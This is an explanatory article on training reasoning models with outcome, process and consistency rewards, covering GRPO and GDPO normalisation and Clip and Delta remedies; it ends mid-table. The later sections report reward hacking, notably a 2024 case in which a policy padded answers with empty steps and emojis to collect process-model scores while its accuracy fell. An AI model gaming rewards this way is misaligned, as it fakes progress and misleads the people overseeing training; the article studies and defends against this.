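# Combining outcome, process and consistency rewards when training reasoning models, and how process rewards get gamed

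## Three kinds of reward and how training uses them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, some procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers decide what the reward measures, and this decision matters because training strengthens whatever earns reward, including behaviour that nobody wanted.

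The model being trained is called the policy. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write it as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of the next token $a$ (a word or piece of a word) given the state $s$, which is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. A response, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete attempt, including the reasoning and the final answer. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

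An outcome reward scores only the final result, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It is called a verifiable reward when a rule can compute it, by matching a known answer or running tests on a program.

A process reward scores the intermediate steps. No simple rule can determine whether a line of reasoning is sound, so the scores usually come from a second model, called a process reward model (PRM). An outcome reward model takes the problem and the whole response and returns one number, while a PRM returns a number for each step, given the problem and the steps before it (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*).

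A consistency reward scores agreement, either between several responses to the same problem or between a response's reasoning and its own answer, so it needs no answer key. The idea builds on majority voting. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used majority voting after training, sampling 96 solutions to a problem and choosing the most common final answer. A consistency reward uses the same kind of count during training.

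Suppose a box holds 20 pens and four children take 3 each. How many remain? The right answer is 8, and the policy writes:

1. The children take 4 × 3 = 12 pens.
2. That leaves 20 − 12 = 9 pens.
3. The answer is 9.

| Reward | What it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The final answer against the known answer, 8 | 0 |
| Process | Whether the solution is correct up to and including each step | 1, 0, 0 |
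| Consistency between responses | Match with the most common answer, where four responses gave 9, 9, 9 and 8 | 1 |
| Consistency within the response | Whether the stated answer follows from the reasoning | 1 |

The process scores show that the error is in the subtraction. The last line copies the result of that step, so a judge who looked at that line alone might pass it. It gets 0 here under Uesato and colleagues' rule that every step from the first major mistake onwards counts as incorrect. Both consistency rewards give the wrong answer full marks. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the policy is usually right, and training on majority votes can lead the policy to give the same answer to every question.

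### From a reward to a change in the policy

Most experiments on these rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its mathematics model DeepSeekMath. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional model, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and instead compares several responses to the same problem, as *G3PO* (2026) explains.

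The policy first samples a group of $G$ responses to one problem. A rule or a reward model then gives each response a reward $r_i$. The next step turns each reward into an advantage, the number that decides how strongly training pushes the response up or down:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If four responses have outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the two correct responses more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, by equal amounts.

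That calculation divides the sum of the squared differences by the number of responses. Some software divides by one less than that number, which gives advantages of about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, the group size and how varied the rewards are. Programmers also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but if every response in a group has the same outcome, the advantages are still zero.

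The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Some researchers have proposed leaving out the division, but according to the textbook, this weakens the signal from hard problems with only a few correct responses, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

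The last step changes the policy's probabilities. For each token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. In the usual form, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out for 0/1 outcome rewards, training maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

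minus a KL penalty. The clip limits the size of each update. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a good response brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight, and DeepSeek used 0.04 in its first GRPO run. The penalty helps protect against a faulty reward, because a learned reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. It also limits what the policy can discover. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a recipe that omits the penalty to encourage exploration and rewards only correctness.

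Process rewards need a different calculation, since each response now has several scores. DeepSeek's original version takes the mean and standard deviation over all the step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. If the group consists of the pens solution, with scores 1, 0, 0, and a correct three-step solution, with scores 1, 1, 1, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. A score of 1 becomes +0.71 and a score of 0 becomes −1.41, so the three steps of the wrong solution have advantages of −2.12, −2.83 and −1.41. The correct multiplication gets a negative advantage because its sum includes the low scores of the later steps. The faulty subtraction has the most negative advantage, so training discourages it most.

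### Why add a process reward

An outcome reward is sparse because a response of thousands of tokens may receive only a single number at the end. *VeriGate* (2026) presents step scores as the remedy. GRPO with an outcome reward also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so in the pens solution the correct multiplication and the faulty subtraction would be treated alike. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much of the total reward to attribute to each step.

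This complaint is only partly right, because outcome rewards can give different steps different credit when responses share an opening. Suppose two responses begin with the same correct multiplication, but only one reaches the right answer. The shared opening gets +1 in one response and −1 in the other, which roughly cancel, so training mainly affects the part where the responses differ. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training with a PRM that scores a shared opening by the average outcome of the responses that begin with it. Such overlaps are very common in practice. The credit is still coarse, because everything after the point where a response diverges from the others gets a single score.

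Outcome rewards also reinforce lucky guesses. If a model writes 4 × 3 = 14 and then 20 − 14 = 8, it makes two mistakes but still reaches the correct answer, 8, and earns full reward. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind examined, among other questions, how often correct answers come from faulty reasoning. Their study was the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their form of reinforcement learning was simpler than GRPO and repeatedly trained the model to imitate its own best responses.

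Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final-answer error rates. A model that imitated human-written solutions, which they count as process supervision, got 22.3% of problems wrong, while one that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% wrong. To compare the reasoning, they asked people to look for wrong steps in responses whose final answer was right. For models that had not trained on human-written solutions, reinforcement learning against the final answer left at least one wrong step in 12.4% of these responses at best. Training against a learned reward model instead cut the figure to 5.5%. A model that trained first on human-written solutions and then against a process reward model (PRM) reached 3.8%.

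The PRM does not account for all of that improvement. A model that also started from human-written solutions, but then trained only on final answers, reached 3.7% when a reward model picked the best of its responses. The measurements are also noisy. The 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must agree on a mistake, and 22.8% if one is enough.

In 2023 a team at OpenAI repeated the comparison on MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, and found that process supervision was clearly better. Its best model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. The team used the PRM to choose among finished solutions, not to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues surveyed the later literature and concluded that PRMs are often the better choice for selecting or searching among solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Outcome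 rewards can do better there, and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

### Where step scores come from

A PRM learns from labelled examples of steps, and the earliest labels came from people. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning an incorrect statement or a step that must be undone before the solution can succeed. After cleaning, this gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. The OpenAI team released a larger set, PRM800K, with 800,000 labels. Human labelling is slow and expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) notes that it is hard to extend to subjects that require expert knowledge.

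Scoring steps with sampled continuations is cheaper than human annotation. A program takes the solution up to a given step, has a model finish it several times, and scores the step by the share of attempts that reach the known answer. Math-Shepherd, an influential early system, automated labelling in this way. In the pens problem, perhaps seven of eight continuations succeed after the multiplication, and one of eight succeeds after the faulty subtraction because it corrects the error. The steps then score 0.875 and 0.125, whereas a human annotator would have given them 1 and 0. MiPS, the method in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), trains the PRM to predict these scores directly.

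Unlike human labels, these percentages estimate the chance of eventual success. Liu and colleagues point out that a logically correct step need not raise that chance. A valid algebraic substitution, for example, may not bring the solution any closer. The score also depends on the model that continues the solution, because a poor step may barely lower the chance of success if that model is good at repairing mistakes.

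The remaining option is to ask another language model to judge each step, sometimes keeping only labels on which the judge and the sampled continuations agree. A discriminative PRM returns only a score, while a generative PRM, like a language model judge, writes out its assessment and derives the score from that. The written assessment is easier to inspect but takes more compute to produce. Whatever the source of the labels, someone also has to decide where each step ends, because language models do not write in uniform steps.

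### The argument that outcomes carry enough information

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under standard conditions on the data, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. This challenges the assumption behind the effort put into process supervision, which is that final outcomes give the learner too little information.

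Their construction turns outcome data into process data. The learner starts with a set of responses and only the total reward for each. It uses least squares to fit a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the step rewards in each response add up as closely as possible to the known total. It then uses these estimated step rewards as if they had been given.

If the estimated totals are nearly right, the estimates for parts of a response must also be accurate, at least where the data are plentiful. This matters because an estimate that is too high on one step and too low on the next still gives the right total, but a new policy that takes only one of those steps would inherit the error. The proof uses states that many responses pass through. If the estimate were badly wrong before such a state in some responses, the error would combine with many different continuations and could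 not cancel in all of them.

"Plentiful" has an exact meaning here. For each state and action, divide how often the new policy reaches it by how often the policy that produced the data did. The largest such ratio is the state-action coverage coefficient, $C_{sa}$. With $H$ steps and $n$ responses, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

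where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Earlier reasoning relied on the same ratio for whole responses, which can be exponentially larger. If the new policy is twice as likely to make each of ten independent choices, the ratio for any single choice is 2 and the ratio for the whole sequence is 1,024.

The result is less reassuring for language models than it first appears. A language model's state contains all the text so far, so two responses share a state only if they have matched word for word up to that point. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that the two coverage measures are then essentially the same. The same large coefficient applies to process supervision, so the comparison between process and outcome supervision still holds, but the guarantee may require more data than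 anyone has. The polynomial factor is not small either, since with coverage fixed, solutions ten times as long need about a thousand times as many responses for the same bound.

The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards measure sound reasoning, a lucky guess breaks the assumption, because its outcome is 1 even though its steps are bad. The theorem still undermines the claim that step labels are necessary in principle. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in experiments probably reflects the limits of current algorithms.

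In the same paper, Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step by how much it changes the expected outcome leads to the same best policy as the true reward. This change is called the advantage in reinforcement learning. Rewarding the expected outcome after the step, without subtracting the expected outcome before it, can lead to a worse policy. In the pens problem, if six of eight attempts from the start succeed, the multiplication would earn 0.875 − 0.75 = +0.125 and the subtraction 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.75.

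### Gaming

Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without doing better at the task it was meant to measure. Outcome rewards are only proxies for the true reward, since they also credit lucky guesses. PRMs are proxies with the added weakness of being models trained on imperfect data, and *VeriGate* warns that a policy trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors.

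Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise without limit. They call a proxy hackable with respect to a true reward if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, a choice that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. This is no longer true if the robot can decide at random whether to clean a room. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores an average of 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy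 and is worth 1 to the owner, so the policy that is worse for the owner gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Language models choose actions by probability. Over the set of all policies that do this, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The same is true when only policies close to the best are considered. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, but a training method that adjusts probabilities continuously does not stay within a finite set.

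Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never reach them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a policy actually games its reward. In earlier tests that they cite, researchers built proxies by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five. In a typical run with hacking, the proxy and true reward rise together for a time, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising, so the collapse doesn't show in the training score.

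They conclude that, in practice, developers who keep optimising a reward must limit either the policies available or the amount of optimisation. The KL penalty is a mild limit of this sort. It penalises policies that are far from the reference policy, but a large enough proxy reward can still outweigh the penalty, and a small change in policy may be enough to produce behaviour that the proxy rewards too highly.

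## What happens when several rewards are added together

Developers often want more than a correct answer from a response, such as sound steps, a fixed output format or a limited length. They usually give each goal its own reward, add the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (January 2026) argue in *GDPO* that this discards information. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them together.

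### The fault that GDPO corrects

Suppose the policy writes two responses to a problem, and two rewards can each be 0 or 1. The first response meets neither goal. If the second meets one goal, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it meets both, they are 0 and 2. Doubling the gap between the totals also doubles the standard deviation, so GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. Training pushes no harder towards a response that meets both goals than towards one that meets a single goal. (This example computes the standard deviation with one less than the number of responses, unlike the others below.)

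GDPO normalises first and adds afterwards. If $r_{k,i}$ is the $k$-th reward of response $i$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that reward, then

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\ldots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\ldots,r_{k,G})}$$

With both weights at 1, a response that beats the other on one reward and ties with it on the second gets +0.71 from the reward it wins and 0 from the tie. A response that wins on both rewards gets +1.41 in total.

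A second step rescales these sums over the whole batch, meaning all the responses to all the problems in one training step:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

Without this step, advantages would grow with every reward a developer added. Each normalised reward already averages zero within its group, so in practice the step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. An advantage of 1.41 therefore stays twice as large as one of 0.71. When Liu and colleagues left the step out, some runs failed to converge.

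They also argue that GDPO can distinguish between responses with equal totals, but their example fails when the rewards are weighted equally. It has three responses, with first rewards of 1, 1, 0 and second rewards of 0, 0, 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. But the second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the two sets of normalised values are exact opposites and GDPO's sums are also zero.

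GDPO can give different advantages to responses with equal total rewards when the group meets one goal more often than the other. For example, suppose four responses have first rewards of 1, 0, 1, 1 and second rewards of 0, 1, 1, 0. The first two responses each have a total of 1, so GRPO gives both an advantage of −0.58. GDPO gives them −0.42 and −0.73, with the second response scoring lower because it alone missed the first goal.

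It is debatable whether GDPO improves on GRPO. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO's advantage depends on a response's rewards only through their total, and treats this as a defect. But a developer who values two goals equally has no reason to prefer one of two responses with the same total. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding raw rewards preserves the chosen weights, while GDPO in effect replaces each weight $w_k$ with $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the reward's standard deviation on a given problem.

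### The GDPO experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and coding. In tool calling, the policy writes a request to an external program. One reward was for the request's correctness (from −3 to 3) and the other for its format (0 or 1). They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on this task for 100 steps with four responses per problem, and averaged five runs. In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens, and trained for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. In coding, they rewarded the share of tests passed and short responses, and in a second version they also rewarded code that compiled and ran without crashing.

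| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Other goal, GRPO | Other goal, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% correct format | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% correct format | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% too long | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% too long | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3 4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% too long | 0.1% |
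| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B, two rewards | 63.2% | 65.8% | 14.2% too long | 14.3% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1 7B, three rewards | 65.6% | 65.6% | 19.3% too long | 15.8% |

AIME is a hard American mathematics competition. CodeContests is a set of programming problems, and its accuracy figure is the share of tests passed. The AIME rows are GDPO's most favorable results. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen. With three coding rewards, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates on all four test sets, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

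Both methods also lowered the models' AIME accuracy, which was 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7% before training. The length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. The smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO, whereas under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

### When every response has the same outcome

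Suppose a policy receives an outcome reward of 0 or 1 plus $w$ times a process score $p_i$. If all the responses in a group are correct, the total for each is $1 + w p_i$. The mean is $1 + w\bar{p}$, so subtracting it removes the outcome reward. What remains is $w(p_i - \bar{p})$, and the standard deviation of the totals is $w\sigma_p$. GRPO therefore gives

$$A_i = \frac{w(p_i - \bar{p})}{w\,\sigma_p} = \frac{p_i - \bar{p}}{\sigma_p}$$

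The weight $w$ cancels, so the advantages are the same whether it is 1 or 0.1. With process scores of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, the mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, which gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Even if a developer chose 0.1 to keep the process reward's influence small, that reward alone determines this update, and training discourages two correct responses because of differences of a few hundredths in their process scores.

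The weight does matter in a group with both correct and wrong responses. If the same four process scores go to two correct responses (0.80 and 0.82) and two wrong ones (0.84 and 0.86), with $w = 0.1$, the advantages are +0.998, +1.002, −1.002 and −0.998. The gap of 0.02 between the two correct responses changes their advantages by 0.004, whereas in the all-correct group it changed them by 0.89, over 200 times as much. As a policy improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so the process reward determines a growing share of the updates even at a fixed weight.

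The small constant added to the denominator gives little protection. With the value of 0.0001 that Olaleye and colleagues use, the largest advantage is still about 1.28 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.93 at a weight of 0.01.

The same algebra applies when every response is wrong, and the result may be worse, because training then makes the wrong answers with the best secondary scores more likely. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce several tokens at once and found that the reward for speed dominated the update in groups with no correct response, which often led to reward hacking. They discard such groups and sample new problems. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a similar failure with a length reward that also applies to wrong answers. When outcomes are equal, the responses differ only in length, and the updates pull the policy towards responses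 of zero length.

### What happens to the weight under GDPO

In the all-correct group, GDPO's outcome term is zero and its process term is $w$ times the normalised score. With $w = 0.1$, the sums are −0.134, −0.045, +0.045 and +0.134. If a format reward with weight 1 also varied in this group, its normalised values would be added at full size and those of the process reward at a tenth, so at this stage the weights scale the rewards as the developer intended.

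The batch-level step can undo this. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the groups in the batch have mixed outcomes, the process scores vary in every group, and they are unrelated to the outcomes. The standard deviation of the sums over the batch is then $\sqrt{f + w^2}$, and GDPO divides everything by it. The best response in the all-correct group ends up with

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1.34\,w}{\sqrt{f + w^2}}$$

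| Share of groups with mixed outcomes | Final advantage of the best response, $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.95 |
| None | 1.34 |

With GDPO, a smaller weight still gives a smaller update as long as the outcome varies somewhere in the batch. If no other reward varies anywhere in the batch, the weight cancels, just as it does in GRPO when no other reward varies within the group. GDPO therefore helps when batches are large and varied, but it helps less as the policy comes to solve nearly all its training problems.

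The GDPO experiments confirm that reward weights give poor control over training. For the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The cancellation cannot fully explain this, since the same thing happened under GDPO. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the difference in difficulty between the rewards, because a policy optimizes the easier one first at almost any weight.

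Changing the reward itself worked better: the model received the length reward only when its answer was also correct, so the reward could no longer favour short wrong answers. Under GDPO, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, but the share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the same change, GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its responses were over the limit.

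### Large, easy and opposing rewards

Adding raw rewards also lets one of them drown out the others. For two rewards, the variance of the total is

$$\text{Var}(r_1 + r_2) = \text{Var}(r_1) + \text{Var}(r_2) + 2\,\text{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

and GRPO divides by its square root. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, give an example with three rewards in which one varies on a much larger scale. That reward's variance is 14.17 out of a total of 15.55, so it alone supplies 91% of the quantity that sets the denominator. The same reward dominates the numerator, and differences in the smaller rewards hardly affect the advantages.

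An easy reward can dominate for a while even if its scale is ordinary. Early in training, some responses may follow the required format while almost none reach the right answer, so most of the reward differences within a group come from format. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, observed a format reward that reached its ceiling early, and say it then dominated the total reward. It does raise the total, but once every response in a group earns it, subtracting the group mean removes it, so it affects the advantages mainly while it is rising.

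When one reward tends to be high where the other is low, their covariance is negative and the denominator shrinks. Suppose two long responses are correct and earn 1 each, while two short responses are wrong but earn 0.9 each for brevity. The totals differ by only 0.1, yet GRPO gives the correct responses an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, the same as if correctness were the only reward. If the brevity reward were 1.1, the wrong responses would get the +1. So when two rewards nearly cancel, GRPO still makes a full-sized update, and the small difference between them determines its direction. GDPO, with weights of 1 and 0.9, gives advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 before the batch-level step.

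### Whether separate normalisation helps in general

Later studies from 2026 give mixed results. Zhu and colleagues normalised a format reward and an accuracy reward separately when training a 2-billion-parameter model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars, and gained between 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 2% over GRPO on questions about images. In the LightningRL experiments, removing separate normalisation cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 90.3% to 85.3%.

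Other comparisons found little or no benefit from GDPO. *CorrGRPO* trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model with seven rewards. Average accuracy under GRPO and GDPO differed by no more than 0.2 points at the three smaller sizes. At the largest size, 7 billion parameters, GDPO led by 1.6 points.

Olaleye and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on tool calling again, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out problems, GRPO scored 0.479 and GDPO 0.474 with two rewards. With three, GRPO scored 0.397 and GDPO 0.446, though GRPO's results varied widely between runs. With four, GRPO scored 0.521 and 0.517 in two runs, and GDPO scored 0.517 and 0.515. GDPO collected clearly more reward during training with four rewards, but the resulting model was no more accurate on the held-out problems.

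*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes the clearest failure. A run with plain GDPO and five rewards failed, and none of three modified versions beat a baseline that made the secondary rewards depend on correctness. The paper's diagnosis was that normalising every reward had diluted the correctness signal.

This can happen because GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, which stretches every reward to the same spread, including one that hardly varies. In the mixed group above, two correct responses have process scores of 0.80 and 0.82, and two wrong ones have 0.84 and 0.86. With equal weights, adding the raw rewards leaves both correct responses well above both wrong ones. GDPO instead gives advantages of −0.34, +0.55, −0.55 and +0.34, in the same order. One correct response now has a negative advantage and one wrong response a positive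 one, because a spread of 0.06 in the process scores counts about as much as the difference between right and wrong. If that spread is only noise in the process reward model, training amplifies the noise.

Olaleye and colleagues point to the same risk in their own experiment. Their length reward could vary only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among responses that passed a basic check. When all four responses in a group passed, GDPO scaled these small differences up to match the spread of any other reward. Rewards of 0 or 1 cause less trouble in groups of four, because their standard deviation is about 0.5 whenever they vary. The problem is worse in larger groups. If one response in sixteen breaks the format, separate normalisation gives it −3.87 for that reward alone. The constant $\epsilon$ helps only when a reward is almost identical across the group.

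### Leaving out the division

GRPO and GDPO both divide by the group's standard deviation, and some researchers remove this step. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that the division gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 much the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. In a diagnostic run, a 7-billion-parameter model improved faster and reached a higher peak reward with the mean subtracted but no division. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. The lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound.

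*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) traced a training collapse to dividing by the group's standard deviation. The experiments added a reward for an agent's own predictions to its task reward, and training collapsed under GRPO and a related method that uses the same division when the task reward varied little within groups. Two methods without that division did not collapse. Neither did one that normalises over the whole batch, though this last result comes from a single run. The paper recommends subtracting the mean only, and found that normalising the rewards separately worked less well.

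In the GDPO experiments, however, removing GRPO's division kept the tool-calling model from learning the format. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as before, but 0% of its test responses followed the format. A likely reason is the difference in scale, since the correctness reward had a range of 6 and the format reward a range of 1. When the responses in a group tied on correctness, GRPO's division enlarged the format differences enough for the policy to learn from them. The same effect that lets a minor process reward dominate a group with equal outcomes can therefore also be what allows the model to learn from a useful minor reward.

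As a compromise, CorrGRPO adds the raw rewards as GRPO does, but divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between them, counting each varying reward's correlation with itself as 1. If only the process reward varies in a group, the divisor is 1. The all-correct group then gets advantages of −0.003, −0.001, +0.001 and +0.003 at a weight of 0.1, so the weight keeps its effect. In the coding experiments, CorrGRPO had the highest average accuracy at all four model sizes. At the largest size, it averaged 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO.

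### Normalisation does not repair a faulty reward

All these methods set how much each reward counts, but none of them tests whether a reward measures the right thing. Hu and colleagues state that their normalisation does not correct biased or misspecified rewards.

A more elaborate correction can create a bad incentive. Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that removes the overlap between correlated rewards, so that training does not count the same success twice. On grade-school mathematics, they gave correctness a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.3, and paid the format reward only for correct answers. The two rewards initially had a correlation of about 0.98. At that correlation, the method changes the weights to 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format, so it rewards the policy for breaking the format. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training while accuracy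 kept rising.

If a process reward model wrongly gives its highest score, 0.86, to a correct response padded with useless steps, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +1.34 in the all-correct group. GDPO with a weight of 0.1 gives it +0.13 before the batch-level step. The policy may take longer to learn padding under GDPO, but both methods reward it.

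## Models that repeat correct steps to collect process reward

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) described an early case of this padding in real training. Their policy learned to add steps that the PRM rated as correct but that did nothing to solve the problem. They also proposed two remedies, called Clip and Delta.

### The 2024 experiment

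Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics questions with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy wrote eight responses to each question. A response with $K$ steps earned

$$R = 5c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

minus a KL penalty, where $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $s_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, between 0 and 1.

The PRM learned from sampled continuations. A step counted as correct if a 7-billion-parameter model, continuing from that step, reached the right answer in any of eight attempts. A needless step therefore counted as correct as long as the model could still solve the problem after it.

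The sum of the step scores has no upper limit. A correct answer adds 5 to the reward, while six needless steps that score 0.95 each add 5.7. Splitting one step into several also raises the sum. The number of steps and the length of the responses rose sharply during training. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Training with the correctness reward alone raised it to 30.6%.

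In one example, the policy was asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. It wrote "Understand pattern" (score 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), and continued in this way without calculating anything. Each later step was a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20, which still added to the total. The response received a total reward of 146.42, of which at most 5 could have come from a correct answer.

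To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues padded a finished solution by hand. In one version they appended lines such as "Step done", and in another they repeated a step from the middle. Both padded versions had far higher summed PRM scores than the original.

Two common precautions against long responses did not reliably remove the incentive to repeat correct steps. Length normalisation divides the total score by the number of steps, but the average still rises when the policy adds steps that score above it. A length penalty deducts a fixed amount per step, so the policy still gains from any step that scores more than the deduction. Normalising the PRM scores, as DeepSeek did, only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

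### Clip and Delta

Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Good steps then earn nothing and poor steps cost something, so a response cannot gain by adding steps.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

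The last step gets no process reward because the correctness reward already covers it.

Suppose a response has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Under Delta the total is

$$(0.9 - 0.6) + (0.6 - 0.8) + 0.8 + 0 = 0.9$$

Every score after the first is either added once and subtracted once or left out, so the total equals the first score. If the first step scores 0.9 and the policy repeats it three more times, each repeat adds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the total stays at 0.9. The total can't exceed 1, however long the response is.

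| Method | Rewards for the four steps | Total | Total with the first step repeated three times |
|---|---|---|---|
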